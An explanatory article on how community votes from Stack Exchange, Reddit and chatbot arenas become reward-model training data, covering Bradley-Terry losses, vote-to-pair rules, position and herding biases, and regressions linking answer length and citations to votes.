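# Bias in Reward Models Trained on Community Votes, and How to Detect It

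## How do community votes become a reward model?

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Some papers call it a "preference model". Developers use reward models because people cannot grade every answer a chatbot produces during training, while a reward model can score them all at little expense. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, so the scores shape how the chatbot writes even when they are wrong.

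The judgements behind the scores come from people. For the best-known chatbots, professional annotators compare answers under written instructions. Another source is community voting, in which a site's ordinary users upvote or downvote an answer or choose between two. Votes are plentiful and cheap to collect, but voters follow no common instructions and can favour an answer for its tone, length or place on the page as well as for its accuracy. Bias here means a systematic gap between the score and the quality it should measure. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported a clear case of this bias. A reward model they trained on upvotes alone gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly.

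### Training on preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one question and a label marking the preferred answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and add one small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score. The score is written $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers).

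The developers then need a link between two scores and a human choice. The usual link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so developers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, which is always positive. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ this gives

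$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by $e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)}$ gives the second. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one answer leads by 1 point, its chance rises to 73%, and if it leads by 2 points, to 88%.

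Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,y^-) - r_\theta(x,y^+)}\big).$$

If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the preferred answer trails by 2 points, it is 2.13, so the pairs the model gets badly wrong count the most. This loss is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained with it. Its developers made one pass through the data and found that longer training did not help.

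The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. The label is also relative. As Lambert points out in the chapter on preference data, the chosen answer may be wrong, because one answer wins even when both are wrong. The loss also has no term for why an answer was chosen. If longer answers win more often in the data, a change to $\theta$ that raises the scores of long answers will tend to lower the loss, whether or not their length made them better.

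Rosset and colleagues used a different formula, the margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\big).$$

Here $f$ is the reward model, $x^+$ is the question joined to the preferred answer, $x^-$ is the question joined to the rejected answer, and $\lambda$ is the margin, the lead that the preferred answer should have. Once the lead reaches $\lambda$, the loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the model. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always reduces it. A developer can also set $\lambda$ separately for each pair, to require a larger lead when the vote was lopsided than when it was close.

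In this literature, "margin" can also mean a term $m$ that reflects how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that Meta subtracted this term inside the Bradley-Terry loss for Llama 2, giving $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-) - m)$. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### Using the scores

In reinforcement learning the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

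$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot under training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions $x$ and the answers $y$ that it generates. The second term penalizes the chatbot for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a variant in which the chatbot writes a group of answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer earns credit for scoring above the group's mean.

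Best-of-N is simpler. The developer has a chatbot generate N answers to one question, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chatbot does not change. Wang and colleagues set N at 256 in one experiment and 64 in another. If the developer then trains the chatbot on the winning answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling. Lambert recommends generating at least 10 to 30 answers per question for rejection sampling.

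### Votes on human answers and votes between chatbots

On Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Quora, people write answers and other people vote each one up or down. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. Each answer collects its own votes, often over a long period. A developer later uses the tallies to compare answers, though people on the site may never have compared them directly.

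A training pair needs two replies to the same post with different vote tallies, which excludes a large part of Stack Exchange from the start. Wang and colleagues found that most posts there have only one reply, that many replies have no upvotes, and that most replies receive fewer than ten.

Public arenas produce the other kind of vote. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user puts a question to two chatbots, sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each vote that isn't a tie is already a preference pair. The votes are also on chatbot answers, the kind of text the reward model will later score, whereas forum votes are on human writing. According to Lambert, some operators of such interfaces train future models on the votes, while others use them only to compare models. Many chatbot applications also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which doesn't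 produce a preference pair.

Developers turn to votes mainly because human comparisons are expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract. Forum votes already exist, and there are far more of them. Wang and colleagues built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, while the three ready-made preference datasets they used for comparison held roughly 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000.

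*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the first large use of community votes to train reward models, at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained their models in three stages: ordinary language-model training, then "preference model pre-training" on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, and finally training on a small dataset of the judgements they cared about. The middle stage reduced the number of examples needed in the last.

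When Askell and colleagues used only the preference loss in the middle stage, the benefit transferred poorly to other tasks, and the result was typically worse than skipping the stage. The benefit transferred well once they also trained the model to predict the text of the better answer. They suspected that the preference loss alone tends to teach "trivial" features, such as text length and the frequency of certain words, but they did not measure those features.

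Others followed in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Stack Exchange data for its chatbot StackLLaMA. Researchers at Stanford released a dataset of Reddit pairs and two reward models, SteamSHP-Large and SteamSHP-XL, trained on those pairs and on human comparisons from Anthropic. The dataset's successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has between 1 and 10 million examples from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft, mixed upvote pairs with several kinds of artificial pairs. By 2025, a major developer was using votes in its production process. Wang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, started a reward model from their Stack Exchange model, trained it further on in-house comparisons and used it in the team's internal reinforcement learning.

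Researchers have since applied the approach to signals that resemble votes. *IdeaReward* (2026) describes a reward model for research ideas, trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss on 19,670 pairs that come partly from citation counts and peer reviews.

None of the finished reward models in the systems by Anthropic, Microsoft and Qwen learned from votes alone. Upvote-only models, which are trained only on which answer got more upvotes, are mostly used for research. They are useful for this because no other training data can obscure what they learned from the votes.

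### Turning tallies into pairs

Every developer who uses forum votes has to decide when one tally beats another.

Askell and colleagues score a Stack Exchange answer with $u$ upvotes by rounding $\log_2(1+u)$ to the nearest whole number and adding 1 if the asker accepted the answer. An answer with a negative vote count gets −1. They then draw two answers with different scores and label the higher one as better, skipping questions where no two scores differ. Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes. All tallies from 22 to 44, for instance, round to 5. Acceptance therefore counts for about as much as a doubling of the votes. This method produced 5.8 million training pairs. For Reddit, the team labelled the comment with more upvotes as better, using only subreddits (topic forums) that they judged to be of high quality, and obtained 1.1 million pairs.

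Before training, Askell and colleagues also converted each pair in which A beats B into two new comparisons. In the first, "GOOD" followed by A should outscore "BAD" followed by A, and in the second, "BAD" followed by B should outscore "GOOD" followed by B. This discards the finer ranking, yet it raised accuracy on later tasks by about 5 percentage points when the last stage had 500 pairs. Their explanation is that a model may have to unlearn one forum's detailed ranking when the next dataset ranks answers differently.

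In the rule of Rosset and colleagues the answer with more upvotes wins, and acceptance plays no part. The size of the victory sets the margin in the loss:

$$\lambda = \log_{10}\frac{\text{votes}(a^+)}{\text{votes}(a^-)},$$

where $a^+$ is the answer with more votes and $a^-$ the answer with fewer. Ten times as many votes gives a margin of 1. The formula has no value when the losing answer has zero votes, so that case needs a separate convention. The team collected 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, and kept a post only if it had at least two answers, at least one of them with positive votes, and at least one pair in which the winner had 30% more upvotes than the loser.

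Wang and colleagues score each answer by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. They treat the answer with the higher score as the better one, however small the difference.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky, also takes into account the time of posting. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and comment A counts as preferred to comment B only if A has the higher score *and* was posted later. Pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score are left out, because early comments have more time to collect votes and this may fully explain the difference. (One item in the dataset's documentation reverses the time order, but the introduction,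 the data fields and a summary in Stevens (2023), *Predicting Helpful Responses*, all agree with the rule given here.) The creators also required a score of at least 10 for each post and at least 2 for each comment, and excluded comments by moderators and by the post's author.

The time rule does not remove every advantage. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, dataset user rayhou pointed out that Reddit shows high-scoring comments first and collapses others, which brings the leaders still more votes. The creators replied that a later comment must have overcome this disadvantage at some point to win, even if it benefited from the sorting afterwards. They regard the direction of the preference as valid, but they don't regard the score as an unbiased measure of how much users liked the comment.

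It is unclear whether the training data should include pairs decided by only a few votes. The Stanford team trained a model on the cooking forum and got better accuracy on most test pairs when they kept only training pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and found no group consistently better across five benchmarks. These results may not conflict, because the Stanford test measured how well a model predicts further votes on the same forum, where a clear majority is a cleaner signal, while the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used measured other things.

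### One pair under four rules

Suppose a question has two answers with no downvotes. Answer A has 15 upvotes, and the asker has accepted it. Answer B has 40 upvotes. The table applies each rule to this example, treating the answers as Reddit comments in the last row.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | log₂(16) = 4, plus 1 for acceptance = 5 | log₂(41) ≈ 5.36, rounded to 5 | None: the scores are equal |
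| Rosset and colleagues | 15 | 40 | B preferred, with margin log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 0.43 |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 + 1 = 16 | 40 | B preferred |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 15 + 1 = 16 | 40 + 1 = 41 | B preferred if its author posted it after A; otherwise none |

Under the second rule, a reward model that scores B 0.2 above A has a loss of about 0.23, and the loss reaches zero once B leads by 0.43. Under the third rule, the same 0.2 lead gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.60, which keeps falling as the lead grows.

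A small change in the vote counts can make the rules produce opposite labels. If B had 21 upvotes instead of 40, the rule of Askell and colleagues would score it 4 and label the accepted answer, A, as better, while the rules of Rosset and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues would still label B as better. The disagreement is about whether to give more weight to the asker, who had the problem, or to the voters, most of whom did not.

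All four rules assign the label without any check on what the answers claim. The Stanford team state in their documentation that the preferred comment is therefore not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. The one exception they name among their 18 forums is AskHistorians, where strict moderators expect answers to include sources.

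## What decides how many votes an answer gets, besides its quality?

An answer's vote tally depends on how many people read it and how many of them liked it. Before an answer gains a vote, someone has to open the page, read as far as that answer, have an account with voting rights and decide to vote. Two answers of equal quality can fare differently at any of these steps, and a developer who downloads the data sees only the vote totals.

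Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, put part of this process into a statistical model, the Chinese Voting Process. In the model, a visitor first picks an answer to evaluate or writes a new one. The chance of picking answer $j$ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{rank}_j}\right)^{\tau},$$

where $\text{rank}_j$ is the answer's place on the page and $\tau$ measures how strongly a community favours answers near the top. If $\tau$ is zero, place makes no difference. The visitor then votes the answer up with probability

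$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma(q_j + \lambda r_j + \mu s_j + \nu u_j).$$

Here $q_j$ is the answer's underlying quality, $r_j$ and $s_j$ are the positive and negative shares of its existing votes, and $u_j$ is its length relative to the other answers. The weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ come from the data.

Lee and colleagues fitted the model to Amazon product reviews and 82 Stack Exchange forums. In almost every forum, an answer's place on the page predicted the next voter's choice of answer better than vote counts did over the first 50 votes. After that the two did equally well, because the answers with the most votes were usually at the top. Existing votes also helped to predict whether the next vote would be up or down. The model gives extra weight to a vote against the visible majority, so three downvotes followed by three upvotes indicate a better answer than the same votes in the opposite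 order, although both tallies come to zero. The researchers checked their quality estimates against the tone of readers' comments, not the facts, so $q_j$ is closer to what readers would like under equal conditions than to correctness.

### Time and place on the page

Early answers on Stack Exchange get more votes mainly, it seems, because they secure a high place on the page. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes in 250 communities. The median first answer arrived 2.8 hours after the question, and the median accepted answer arrived after 4.5 hours, so an early answer can collect votes for a while without competition. Yet in the paper's regression, an answer's age and order of arrival had little effect of their own, while its place on the page was one of the two strongest predictors of a vote. Stack Exchange sorts answers by score, so early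 votes keep an answer where most people will read it.

A regression of this kind cannot separate the effect of an answer's position on its votes from the effect of its quality. A better test became possible in August 2009, when Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared votes on tied answers before and after the change, mainly on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always put it first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 0.45 in first place and 0.35 in random order. Random order puts it second half the time, so its chance in second place must have been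 about 0.25, a little over half its chance in first place.

The effect was smaller on pages with few answers, which may explain why an earlier analysis that pooled all pages found no significant effect from the same change.

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 498 paid workers chose the most correct of two or eight answers to real questions about English. When the page listed eight answers in random order, workers preferred the ones near the top, but with two answers they leaned towards the second. Other workers saw made-up scores and a list of answers sorted by those scores. They chose from the top half of the list 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight.

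With two answers, the workers' pattern was almost identical to real voting on Stack Exchange's non-technical forums, where the better answer should usually be on top. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman infer that position matters more than quality for most questions. That is a strong claim for this evidence, because two groups can produce the same percentages for different reasons. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more than the workers did, as we would expect if quality also mattered.

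### How a head start can reverse a label

Suppose 4% of the people who read answer A upvote it, and 6% of the people who read answer B upvote that one. B is the better answer by this measure, but A's author posts first, and 400 people visit before B appears. The page then puts A on top because it has more votes. Every visitor reads the top answer, and half of them also read the second.

| Stage | Readers of A | Votes for A | Readers of B | Votes for B |
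|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 visitors, before B appears | 400 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Next 1,000 visitors, A on top | 1,000 | 40 | 500 | 30 |
| Total | 1,400 | 56 | 500 | 30 |

Answer A finishes 26 votes ahead. The rules used by Askell et al., Rosset et al. and Wang et al. would all label A as better. The Stanford rule would discard the pair because A, the answer with more votes, was posted earlier.

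Waiting longer does not help B. Out of every 100 further visitors, A gains four votes and B gains three. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the upvote rates and $s$ is the share of visitors who read the second answer, B catches up only if

$$s\,u_B > u_A.$$

With $s = 0.5$, B would need an upvote rate above 8% to catch up with A. If every visitor read both answers, B would gain two votes on A per 100 visitors and draw level after 800, so the head start is permanent only because answers are sorted by score.

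The reward model's input doesn't include an answer's posting time or position on the page. If these factors affected answers at random, they would add noise to the labels but would not favour any type of text. Suppose readers would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time if both had equal exposure, and uneven exposure flips a fifth of the labels at random. The better answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. It still leads, but its Bradley-Terry lead falls from 2.2 points to about 1.05.

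Luck creates a systematic bias only if the lucky answers share something that shows in their text. Speed of writing is a plausible candidate, because authors who look up sources need more time and tend to post later. There is also evidence that able authors often get the head start. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues cite earlier work on Stack Overflow in which early answers tended to come from users with higher reputation, the points users earn from votes on their posts.

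### Votes that attract votes

Answers ranked higher get more readers, and the score shown beside an answer may also change what those readers think of it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this on a news site similar to Reddit by planting a first vote on randomly chosen comments, so that differences in quality would not explain differences in score. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the average final rating by 25%. A planted downvote drew more downvotes, but extra upvotes from other users outweighed them.

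This herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on IT, economics or general news. The result may therefore not apply to programming forums, which supply much of the Stack Exchange data.

Evidence of herding on question-and-answer sites is weaker. In the experiment with paid workers, the made-up scores had no significant effect once Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman accounted for each answer's position on the page. However, the page always sorted answers by score, so they could not fully separate the effects of score and position.

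Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate the effects of early votes and position from the effect of quality, using records of 1.9 million answers on three Stack Exchange sites (English, mathematics and computer help). A good answer attracts votes both early and late, so a simple regression of late votes on early ones attributes some of the effect of quality to herding. To avoid this, the researchers used two "instrumental variables", which are quantities that affect early votes and affect later votes only through them. These were the delay between question and answer and the order in which answers arrived. The researchers used them to predict each answer's early votes and position, then estimated how the predicted values affected later votes.

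By this method's estimates, simple regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. Position therefore seems to matter more, and herding less, than the raw data suggest. The method works only if early answers are no better than late ones in ways that voters notice. The data cannot confirm this, and it is doubtful if early authors are more expert. Dev and colleagues included the author's reputation in the model to allow for this, but they accept that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise.

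Voters also see who wrote an answer, because Stack Exchange shows the author's reputation and badges below it. In a separate analysis, Dev and colleagues found that gold badges, the rarest kind, substantially raised an answer's votes, while the reputation score had little effect.

Voters can also see which answer the asker accepted. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, and that the difference grew with the number of answers on the page. Later voters may differ from earlier ones, so this doesn't prove that acceptance caused the extra votes. If it did, the rule used by Askell and colleagues counts acceptance twice, once as a bonus point and once through the votes it attracted.

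### Who votes

On Stack Overflow, a user needs 15 reputation points to upvote a post and 125 to downvote one (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*). Users earn points mainly from upvotes on their own posts, so the voters are mostly people whose writing the community has already approved of, and more of them can upvote than downvote. Many of the people who arrive from a search engine, try the code and leave cannot vote.

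Reddit has a lower barrier to voting, but its voters are also self-selected, and they may not read closely. Dev and colleagues describe earlier research in which most Reddit users did not read the articles they voted on. In another study they cite, people chose between the images in 400 pairs without seeing any score or ranking, and Reddit scores predicted their choices poorly. These findings concern links and images, whereas people who vote on a written answer at least have the text in front of them.

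Self-selection can also help. Lee and colleagues cite evidence from Amazon that some users vote to correct a ranking they think is wrong. The extra upvotes in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues look like the same behaviour.

### Votes on outdated answers

An answer keeps its votes when the software it describes changes. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete". A manual check suggested that about three quarters of these answers were out of date. Users had updated the answer in 20.5% of the 669 confirmed cases examined in detail and added a new answer in 6.3%, after an average delay of 118 days.

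Most of these answers were probably already out of date when their authors posted them, rather than good answers that became outdated after people voted for them. In 58.4% of cases, the comment appeared within a day of the answer. The method may exaggerate this share because it finds only answers that someone complained about, and an answer that goes out of date years later may have few readers left to complain.

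In a second check, which did not depend on complaints, Zhang and colleagues found 10,793 answers that mention an internet standard which a newer one has since replaced. Users had updated 5.7% of them. Outdated answers are not always wrong, since 63.8% of the confirmed cases still worked for people with older versions of the software.

Some answers become outdated after people vote on them. Fischer and colleagues examined 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 and report that most relied on methods that became known as unsafe only in 2011 and 2012. Even then, the community was slow to react. The number of new answers using MD5, an old hash function, peaked in 2014, two years after an attack exploited its weakness.

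### How far votes agree with experts

None of this shows how often the answer with more votes is the better one. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked 13 experts in seven fields to judge answers. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In part of the study, the experts compared two human answers from Reddit, one with many upvotes and one with fewer.

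| Field | Experts | Pairs | Expert choices that went to the answer with more upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 40% |

The average across the seven fields is 62.4%, while random guessing would give 50%. With only 65 pairs, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. The experts also disagreed with each other, so no voting system could have matched all of them. They gave an overall preference without checking each claim, so the comparison tests whether voters share experts' taste as much as it tests accuracy. Still, the result suggests that votes contain some information about quality, and that a large minority of vote-based labels would go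 against an expert's choice.

Other results also favour votes. When Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman averaged workers' choices over all positions on the page, much the same answers were the most popular whether or not the page showed scores. The correlation was 0.67 with two answers and 0.80 with eight. Once the effect of position averages out, people evidently still respond to something in the text. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues suggest that votes may be a better standard than the asker's acceptance, because askers relied even more than voters on an answer's position.

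Votes agree with quality much less when ordinary readers cannot see the property that matters. Fischer and colleagues used fixed criteria to label 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code, and found 644 insecure. The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Part of this gap reflects exposure, because the insecure answers were on pages with about 36,600 views on average, almost twice as many as the secure ones. Dividing mean score by mean views gives roughly 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones, a much smaller relative gap.

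A few very popular answers also raise the average for insecure answers. On a test that compares ranks instead of averages, secure and insecure answers did not differ (p = 0.97). So voters did not consistently prefer insecure code, but their votes were almost no help in avoiding it. Acceptance was no better a guide, since 45% of the 536 accepted answers were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. A programmer can see at once whether code makes an error message disappear, and some insecure answers did this by turning off the security check that produced it.

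Security warnings do not seem to reduce the votes that insecure answers get. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), a study of insecure code copied from the site into Android apps, found that insecure answers with a security warning had significantly higher scores than those without one. Popular answers probably attract more readers who can spot the flaw, and they already have their votes by the time one of those readers writes a warning.

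## Which features of an answer do voters reward?

A reward model can learn from the text that winning answers tend to be long, confident or full of links, but it receives no information about posting time or page position. To find out what a reward model can learn from votes, researchers measure which features of the text correlate with winning. Some are surface features, such as length, formatting and the number of citations. Others, such as whether a cited page supports the claim beside it, are relevant to whether the answer is right.

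### Regressing votes on features

The usual method extends the Bradley-Terry model. On an arena, where chatbots write the answers, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_a - s_b + \sum_k \beta_k\, d_k\Big).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the overall strengths of the chatbots that wrote answers A and B, and $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as A's length minus B's. Researchers normalise these differences to put features such as word count and citation count on a common scale. They then choose the strengths and the coefficients $\beta_k$ that make the recorded votes most probable.

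A positive coefficient means answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from their chatbots' strengths. If two chatbots are equally strong and the coefficient for length is 0.334, an answer that is one normalised unit longer than its rival wins $\sigma(0.334)$ = 58% of the time. For human answers on a forum, a constant replaces the chatbot strengths, which makes the formula an ordinary logistic regression.

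The coefficients show association, not causation. Suppose voters always choose a complete answer over an incomplete one and otherwise choose at random. If 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are complete, the long answer is the only complete one in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the short answer is the only complete one in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Votes split evenly in the other 48%, so the long answer wins 36 + 24 = 60% of the time. A regression on length alone would give a positive coefficient even though no voter cares about length and padding a short answer would not win it more votes. Adding completeness to the regression would remove the effect of length, but completeness, like most of the qualities that matter, is hard to measure.

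Controlling for length can also hide a real preference. Voters may like worked examples, but examples add words, so the regression may attribute some of their appeal to length.

### Length and citations on Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applied this method to chatbots that search the web before they answer. The platform of the same name began as a separate tab on Chatbot Arena. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, 11,650 users in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with 13 models and cast 12,652 votes. The site hid the models' names and randomized which answer appeared on the left, so no model consistently benefited from its position, as a forum answer does when it sits high on the page.

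| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a lead of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

The last column applies the formula to two equally strong chatbots. Longer answers did better on every type of question, but the coefficient for length was less than half as large on factual lookups, which made up 19.3% of the questions. Someone who wants a date or a name has less use for extra paragraphs. The coefficient for citations was largest for questions that asked for an analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

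Longer answers usually have room for more citations, so the two features tend to occur together. Arena had already published an analysis of about 7,000 votes from the first four weeks, with separate coefficients of 0.255 for length and 0.234 for citations. In a model that combined length, citation count and the types of source, only length and citation count remained significant. Voters therefore favoured answers with more citations even after the model accounted for length. The format of the citations mattered much less, with a coefficient of 0.044 for a standardised style.

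Miroyan and colleagues also grouped the cited websites by type and estimated a coefficient for each type, holding the number of citations constant. Answers tended to get more votes when they cited technology sites (0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) or social media (0.057), and fewer when they cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The technology sites include Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, and the community sites include Reddit and Quora, so arena users slightly favoured answers that cited the forums from which other developers collect votes.

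Answers that cited Wikipedia may have lost because the articles suited the questions poorly, rather than because users distrust Wikipedia. When the researchers read these losing answers, they found that the articles were often long and only loosely related to the question, or too old for a question about current events. In one example about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

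### Do voters check the citations?

The number of citations doesn't measure their quality, so Miroyan and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of question and collected more than 20,000 of the cited web pages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims, matched each claim to its citation, and used the text of the cited page to label the citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the number of citations with each label to the regression.

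Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.29 and 0.27). In the irrelevant cases, the chatbot had sometimes cited a page on a related topic, invented a connection or drawn a conclusion that went slightly beyond the source. Readers cannot see these problems without opening the link. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may respond to the presence of citations rather than their accuracy.

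The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but limited. Human experts checked only some of the model's labels. Answers with many claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect how many claims the answer makes. The lack of an effect for contradicting citations is even harder to interpret, because voters may not notice contradictions, or the sample may contain too few of them to reveal an effect.

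In a separate experiment, researchers entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general-purpose Text Arena, one with web search but no visible citations and one without search. In 544 contests, users preferred the search version 143 times and the other version 156 times, and declared 245 ties. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. On factual lookups, however, users preferred the search version (p = 0.012). Better information can apparently win votes without visible citations, at least when users ask for facts.

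On Search Arena, where citations were visible, the version without search lost to search models by 90 votes to 126, with 99 ties. This does not isolate the effect of citations, because the opponents, the questions and the users' expectations also differed.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational and do not treat the winning answer as the correct one. Only the person who asked knows what they wanted, and people who choose to vote may differ from those who don't. To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least ±9 percentage points, compared with 50% for random votes. The researchers also note that factually accurate answers may have more citations. They left this question to later work, so part of the citation coefficient could reflect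 voters' preference for accuracy.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A regression can only include features that someone has thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025, also at ICLR 2026) introduces a method that finds features in the data and applies it to seven datasets in three steps.

1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning and style. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few items on a short list of features. Here the list had 32 features, of which about four were active for any pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
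2. **Describe the features.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model, given only the description, judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
3. **Relate the features to votes.** For each feature $j$, the researchers fit the logistic regression

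$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. They report the result as the change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, with length held constant.

A handful of simple, nameable features can predict arena votes almost as well as a reward model. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from such features with those of a reward model they trained on the same data, using AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On arena votes, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance. On Reddit votes, the scores were 0.717 and 0.833, or about 65%. Reddit votes were easier to predict, but the features captured a smaller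 share of what made them predictable.

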